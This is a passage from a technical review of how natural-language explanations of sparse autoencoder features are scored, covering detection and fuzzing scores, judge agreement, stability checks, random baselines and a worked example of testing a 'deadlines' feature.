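The experts may have written worse explanations. For one feature, their explanation about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative explanation would score about 50%, so this one led the scorer to the wrong answer most of the time. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it was accurate when they tested it by hand. But they also set the criteria for calling the human explanations better, and they report no blind comparison.

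For another feature, the human explanation's low score is hard to blame on the experts. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A passage that fits delphi's explanation also fits the human one, and few passages where the feature is silent would contain the two extra phrases, so a careful scorer should have done about equally well with both. The human explanation describes the feature as active on "to" as part of "to date", and the scorer may have mistakenly accepted almost any passage containing "so" or "to", which would include most silent passages. If half the test passages were silent and the scorer accepted every activating one, rejecting only 18% of the silent ones would give $\tfrac12(1+0.18)=0.59$.

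This supports the view that detection and fuzzing favour explanations that a model can apply quickly, whether or not they are more accurate. The nearly equal embedding scores also support this view, because that test doesn't require a language model to turn the explanation into a rule. However, embeddings are less sensitive to details, so they might miss real errors. The agent's behaviour is further evidence, since its explanations became more like delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating any further. It rarely used steering, which doesn't improve the scores.

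Besides style, the explanations can differ in what they describe. For the feature that anticipates words about applications, the human explanation described the output and scored 55%, while delphi's described the input and scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are of this kind. The human score is low on those features because detection tests how well an explanation describes the input, and even an accurate description of the next word helps little with that.

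Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards the view that scores have a ceiling, because features may respond to such mixed text that no short explanation could score higher. They call this view weakly supported. The agent and delphi had similar average scores, and their scores correlated at 0.81 across features. Best scores were also lower for features whose activations spread over more tokens, averaging 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse.

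These figures suggest that some features are harder to explain than others, but the human scores are not further evidence of this. A ceiling would explain why nobody did better than delphi, but not why the experts scored 16 points lower. The agent and delphi also both used Haiku, so their shared limit could come from that model rather than the features. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat them both. Some of its lead may be luck, since picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, but if the lead is real, delphi and the agent had not reached the ceiling. The scorer's failures explain more of the experts' low scores than a ceiling does. A direct test would be to have people apply both sets of explanations to the same passages without knowing who wrote them.

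### Agents under other scores

Agents have done better when explanations are scored by experiment. *SAGE* compared its agent with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, with GPT-5 writing the explanations for both. The agent's explanations averaged 0.59, against 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, when the test was to write new text that activates the feature. The gap was smaller, 0.71 against 0.64, when the test was to predict activations on existing text. In one case Neuronpedia's explanation was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

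*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature activates on text that fits its explanation and does not activate on closely related text that doesn't fit. On 100 Gemma-2-2B features, the paper's agent scored 91.4% and *SAGE* scored 78.3%. However, the paper's agent revises its explanation until it passes this kind of test, whereas *SAGE* was not built around the check on closely related text.

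The tie on LessWrong therefore doesn't mean that agents are useless, because finding a feature's exact limits does little to improve predictions of its activations on ordinary passages. Each agent did best at what its own loop checked, so its explanations need a test that the agent didn't use while writing them.

### Agreement between people and models

Paulo and Belrose regard human judgement as the gold standard and accept model judges only if they agree with it. The level of agreement depends on the statistic. In *C²R*, three people rescored 30 features, using 15 passages for each. GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 97.3% of answers, but the resulting feature scores correlated at only 0.74. The 2.7% disagreement is about 0.4 passages per feature, which is enough to change the order of the features when most have similar scores.

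Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If two judges each answer "no" 90% of the time without reading anything, they will agree on 82% of passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate agreement corrected for chance. A large Qwen model and a panel of three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The model kept 286, the psychologists kept 138, and 103 were on both lists. They agreed on 505 features in all, or 70%, but chance alone would give 56%, so $\kappa\approx0.31$. The model kept three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected almost two thirds of its choices. The model was more lenient than people here, the opposite of the pattern in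 intruder detection. Judges may be less prone to seeing themes everywhere in an intruder trial because it has a right answer, unlike a question about validity.

Ratings of coherence have no right answer either. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated 75 features from 1 to 5 for how well the passages that activated each feature most strongly fitted together. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the two models order features similarly, but they could share a tendency to find themes in unrelated text.

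Good agreement between a model and people justifies using the model in their place on the same task, which makes large samples practical. But establishing that agreement requires a reasonably large comparison. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how some language models route tokens to specialised subnetworks, found no significant difference between human–model and human–human agreement in a small blind study, but a small study could easily miss a real difference. Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two human judges over 40 features, with only three to five trials each. That is higher than one would expect if the judges had seen different trials, so they probably judged the same ones, and whatever made a trial easy or hard affected both judges.

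Agreement between judges can't show that they are right about the feature, because they usually see the same evidence. Two researchers rated 40 of the interpretations in the study by Liu and colleagues, and their pass or fail decisions matched the model's 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. If the agent had missed text on which a feature behaves differently, the researchers and the model could all have approved the same incomplete interpretation. The sentences that misled Bolukbasi and colleagues about BERT's neurons had also looked coherent to people.

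## Checks that a claim about a feature should pass

Adding more judges helps little when they agree about a feature because they have all seen the same passages. A more useful check changes something that should not affect the result, or removes something the result should depend on. The checks that matter depend on which of the four kinds of claim the researchers make.

| Claim | What the check varies | Mistake it catches | What counts as passing | Rough cost |
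|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features are interpretable on average | The explanation, swapped with another feature's | The scorer does well without it | The true explanation beats both the swapped one and the best rule that ignores explanations | One more scorer call per feature |
| | The network's weights, set at random | The score reflects the text, not learning | The trained network scores clearly higher | 1 to 70 GPU hours per network |
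| One SAE is more interpretable than another | The SAE's random start | A lucky training run | The same design wins from every start | 12 GPU hours per SAE |
| | Parts of the SAE, fixed at random | The score needs little training | A clear gap on the measure in question | 36 GPU hours for three baselines |
| This feature means X | The draw of examples | A lucky sample | ICC of at least 0.5, top-$k$ overlap at least twice chance | 10 calls per feature for five draws |
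| | The text, with new examples and near misses | An explanation that is too broad or too narrow | Most examples activate the feature and few near misses do | A few dozen passages |
| | The SAE's random start | A feature peculiar to one run | It recurs in most runs | 12 GPU hours per run |
| The model uses this feature | The feature's activation | A feature with no effect | The predicted words change more than when random features change | A few hundred runs of the model |

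The 12 GPU hours are for an SAE on a 2-billion-parameter model. Only the checks on draws and on explanation-free rules have an explicit pass mark. The other entries under "passing" are judgements that researchers should make before they see the results.

### Repeating the measurement

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the scoring several times, changing only one part of the procedure, then compute the ICC and the overlap between the top-scoring features of two repetitions. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap should be at least twice what chance would give. The default is to change the draw, because draws are easy to vary and often the least stable part. The five-draw experiment on Pythia, with all four scores, took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours. Detection alone would take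 about 2,500 calls for 250 features.

The ICC threshold follows a 2016 guideline in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and van der Ben and colleagues accept that lower values can be good enough for some purposes. What an ICC of 0.5 means in practice is easier to see from pairs of features. If stable differences and errors are both normally distributed, the chance that one draw puts a random pair in the right order is

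$$P = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\mathrm{ICC}} .$$

A score that just passes, with an ICC of 0.5, puts 75% of feature pairs in the right order. At an ICC of 0.75, the figure is 83%. Misordering one pair in four may be acceptable for a rough screening of features, but not for a claim that one of them is the most interpretable.

The overlap threshold is much weaker. With 239 features, as in the Pythia draws, two random sets of ten have an expected Jaccard overlap of $10/468 \approx 0.021$. Twice that is 0.043. If two sets of ten share $o$ features, their overlap is $o/(20-o)$, so a value of 0.043 corresponds to

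$$o = \frac{20\times 0.043}{1.043} \approx 0.8 .$$

A score can pass even if fewer than one of the ten best features reappears on average. An overlap of seven out of ten would be about 25 times chance.

A score can also pass one threshold and fail the other. In the draw experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, none of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 on either model, but four of the eight combinations of score and model passed the overlap test for the top ten features, and two passed it for the top twenty. The multiple of chance also depends on how many features the researchers scored. With 1,000 features, a single shared feature in the top ten is more than ten times chance. Reporting the number of shared features would be clearer than reporting the multiple.

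Passing would still not show that the score is valid, as van der Ben and colleagues say themselves.

The second proposal is a checklist of what papers should report: the text collection, the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the name and version of the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Reporting these details takes almost no effort, and nobody can repeat the test without them.

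The list omits the scorer, the number and kind of silent passages, and whether the explainer had already seen the test passages, all of which change scores. Without the mix of passages, a reader can't tell what accuracy guessing would give. The last omission matters for van der Ben and colleagues' own tests. They call their test passages held out, but their appendix gives the ten strongest passages both as the explainer's examples and as the positive cases for detection. They also identify their main explainer only as Gemini Flash, without the version number that their checklist requires.

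It is unknown how many published studies report enough to be checked. Van der Ben and colleagues' survey of evaluation practice sorts earlier findings by what affects the scores, but doesn't count how many papers report each item. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a careful paper, names its explainer and describes its sampling, but reports autointerp results from a single run, with no measure of stability.

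### Beating rules that ignore the explanation

A stable score can still come from cues in the test items. Chen therefore proposes reporting every score next to the best score that any explanation-free rule gets on the same items. For a scorer $f$ and a set of rules $\mathcal{G}$, the result is a pair:

$$\Big(\mathrm{score}(f),\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{score}(g)\Big).$$

The scorer's result counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the result of a rule that only reads the marks, and if shuffling the explanations brings it down to the rule's result or below. Suppose the marked words in the activating passages are "Friday", "Monday" and "Tuesday", while those in the silent passages are unrelated. A scorer could group the weekdays together and do well with any explanation. Shuffling the explanations would reveal this, but comparing the scorer with the rule would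 not.

Chen wants researchers to choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules can win by luck. But a short list can miss the important cue, as it did on delphi's centred passages, so passing the test shows only that a scorer beat the rules on the list.

A simulation score can fall below that of a baseline that ignores the explanation, even when the explanation is good and the scorer uses it. On Neuronpedia's cropped passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a simulation score of 0.386, while always guessing the centre token scored 0.720. The same model clearly used the explanations on passages where position didn't give away the answer. The cropped passages make the test uninformative, since even a very good scorer could score lower than the centre-token guess.

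The criterion also needs a margin of error. Without one, Llama fails on the clean passages, because it scored 0.019 with shuffled explanations and the best fixed position scored 0.015. A difference of 0.004 across 49 features is too small to be meaningful.

Better test passages would reduce the need for such comparisons. Chen's clean passages, for example, have the activation at a random position. Before building them, Chen decided that the correlation between guessing the centre token and the activations should be between −0.05 and 0.05. The first attempt placed too many activations near the ends, so Chen discarded it before scoring anything.

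Joining four of Neuronpedia's short passages into one was easier but didn't work, because the activations moved to the centres of the four pieces. Guessing those four places scored 0.496, about the same as the 0.476 Jev got by reading the explanations.

Anyone who builds new test passages should first check that they can reproduce known activations. GPT-2's SAE was trained on text that began with a special marker, and omitting it could have spoiled the clean passages too. Without the marker, the vector for the first real word became about 29 times as long as usual, and that word received most of the SAE's activation. The recomputed activations then had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 with the marker.

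For fuzzing, Chen proposes matched marks, which copy the marks of each activating passage onto a silent passage of the same length. Any rule that uses only the marks would then score 0.5, though nobody has tested the method on real items. It requires equal numbers of silent and activating passages, whereas Neuronpedia's runs typically have five silent passages and twenty activating ones. Copied marks may also land on punctuation or word fragments in the silent passages, which would give a scorer that reads the text a new cue. The shuffled explanations would still be necessary.

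### Damaging a correct explanation on purpose

The statistic that turns answers into a score can also hide mistakes. Chen cites earlier sanity checks of explanation scores by Oikarinen and colleagues (2025). A simple way to check a statistic is to start with a perfect explanation, make it worse in a known way, and see whether the score drops.

Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages and that an explanation fits exactly those. One damaged version fits only 500 of them. Another fits all 1,000 and also 1,000 passages on which the feature is silent. For a scorer that applies each version perfectly, the scores are:

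| Statistic | Exact explanation | Fits half | Fits twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy hardly changes when an explanation is made too narrow or twice too broad, because the feature is inactive on almost every passage. Balanced accuracy, the usual statistic for detection, drops when the explanation is too narrow but barely changes when it is twice too broad. Of the five statistics, only correlation drops clearly in both cases.

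Correlation catches explanations that are too broad only when the passages keep their natural proportions. Most detection tests instead use similar numbers of activating and silent passages. With equal numbers, an explanation that fits every activating passage and about 1% of the silent ones has a correlation of 0.99. Changing the statistic therefore doesn't fix a detection test. Researchers also have to add near misses or estimate how common the described text is.

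### Baselines with random parts

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomized networks as a baseline for interpretability scores. Comparing a trained network with a randomized one gives less information about a single feature than about the average score, because the randomized network has no counterpart to that feature.

For new kinds of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues end *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with a protocol of four steps:

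1. Train the frozen-decoder, frozen-encoder and soft-frozen baselines next to the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings.
2. Test all four on whichever measures are supposed to show that the SAE learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat with several random starts where possible.
4. Look at the gap on each measure separately, without giving an overall pass or fail.

The protocol also specifies how to choose the random directions, because the choice has a large effect. One option is to draw them uniformly, and the other is to draw them so that they vary in the same way as the model's activations. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the second option raised the explained variance of a BatchTopK SAE from 0.430 to 0.570 when the decoder was frozen, but lowered it from 0.475 to 0.112 when the encoder was frozen. The protocol uses the better option for each baseline, which makes the baselines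 harder for the new SAE to beat.

Training three baselines from three starts each would take about 108 GPU hours on this model, in addition to 36 for the new SAE. That is manageable for a laboratory proposing a new design, but a lot for someone who only wants to describe a few features.

The protocol doesn't specify how large a gap should be. With three starts per SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found the trained SAE significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The other 19 comparisons don't show equal performance, because three starts are too few to detect a modest difference reliably. It would be more informative to report the gap with its uncertainty and to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

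The soft-frozen SAE requires each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, and the choice of this limit also affects the result. Raising it to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Even at 0.95, a direction that starts at right angles to a target can reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx 0.31$ with that target, about 15 times the typical cosine between random directions.

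Ideally, researchers would test autointerp on features whose meanings they already know. Artificial data can't provide these, because an artificial feature is just a direction and a record of when it is active, with no text for an explainer to read. It can test whether an SAE finds the right directions, but not whether an explanation is true. Chen cites work that tests explanations on functions with known descriptions, but those functions don't come from an SAE. Models of board games may come closest, because people can state facts about the board in words and check them. Even there, nobody knows beforehand which facts the SAE's features should correspond to.

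### One claim through the checks

Suppose a paper claims that feature 4,112 of an SAE with 16,384 features represents deadlines. The feature's explanation, "deadlines, the date or time by which something must happen", scored 0.91 on fuzzing, third among 250 features. The paper names the text collection and the explainer and describes how examples were chosen, but it used one draw and reports no measure of stability. The checklist is therefore incomplete, and the other checks require new measurements.

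**Cues and shuffled explanations.** A rule that counts marks scores 0.95 on the same fuzzing items, so the explanation's score of 0.91 is no evidence for it. The researchers switch to detection on unmarked passages cut at random places. The explanation has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on these passages, while explanations from other features average 0.51, so the claim passes this check, though with a lower score.

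**New draws.** The 0.80 is the average of five draws, with scores of 0.85, 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90. Their standard deviation is 0.079, so the 95% interval for the mean is

$$0.80 \pm 2.78\times\frac{0.079}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.80\pm 0.10 .$$

Feature 4,112 clearly scores above chance, but it is in the top ten on only one of the five draws, and the ICC across all 250 features is 0.30. The researchers therefore drop the claim that it is among the most interpretable. They could instead rank the features, with some caution, by their averages over all five draws, which would have a reliability of 0.68 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

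One check is to compare the trained network with a copy that has random weights. In the trained network, 50% of features score at least 0.80, compared with 45% in the random copy. A high score is therefore almost no evidence that a feature depends on training. A high-scoring feature might be active on the word "Friday" and a few others wherever they occur.

An explanation of a feature should hold on new text. A language model writes 40 passages about all kinds of deadlines, and only 12 activate the feature. These include 11 of the 15 passages about handing in work, such as essays and reports, but only one of the 25 about other deadlines, such as those for taxes, bills and library books. The researchers narrow the explanation from deadlines in general to "due dates for work that somebody has to hand in".

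They drew the new explanation from the 40 passages, so they can't use the same passages to test it. They write 40 new sentences in which work is due on Friday and 40 similar sentences in which something else happens on Friday. The feature is active on "Friday" in 30 of the first set and one of the second. A feature that responded only to the word would be active about equally often in both sets, so this feature depends on context. This is better evidence than the detection score that the feature reflects something the model learned.

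The near misses still matter because they are common in ordinary text. Suppose that one in twenty uses of "Friday" gives a due date for work. The share of the feature's activations on "Friday" that fit the explanation is then

$$\frac{0.75\times0.05}{0.75\times0.05+0.025\times0.95}\approx 0.61 .$$

About four in ten of these activations don't fit the explanation. This estimate is rough, because one near miss in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which would lower the share that fits to 23%. The researchers should say that the explanation describes a tendency.

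**An autoencoder with a random encoder.** Korznikov and colleagues found a feature for "future events and deadlines" in one of their baselines, so the researchers check whether an SAE with a frozen random encoder has a feature that matches feature 4,112. They use half of their labelled passages to find the feature that best separates due dates from other text, and test it on the other half. Its AUC is 0.74, compared with 0.88 for feature 4,112. Training the encoder helped, but the best of a large set of random features still separates due dates better than chance.

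**Retraining.** The researchers train five more SAEs from different random initializations. The closest feature in each has a cosine similarity with feature 4,112 of 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.55, so the feature recurs in four of the five at the usual threshold of 0.7, but in only one at 0.9. With so few runs, the true recurrence rate at the 0.7 threshold could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the feature could be missing from half of all runs.

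**Removing the feature.** Saying that the feature "represents" due dates suggests that the model uses it to keep track of them. Before the test, the researchers predict that removing the feature will make "late", "submit" and "extension" less likely later in the sentence. On 200 natural passages where the feature is active, removing it lowers the combined probability of these words from 3.0% to 2.9%. Removing random features with similar activations changes the probability by up to 0.3 percentage points in either direction, so the 0.1-point drop is within the noise. Strengthening the feature to ten times its normal maximum makes the model write about deadlines, but the feature never reaches such values on ordinary text.

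The researchers withdraw the claim that the model uses the feature. They haven't shown that the model doesn't use it, since other features may carry the same information and make up for its loss. They can still claim that, in this SAE and on text like theirs, feature 4,112 is active on most due dates for written work, on few other deadlines, and on some unrelated text that the explanation doesn't cover.
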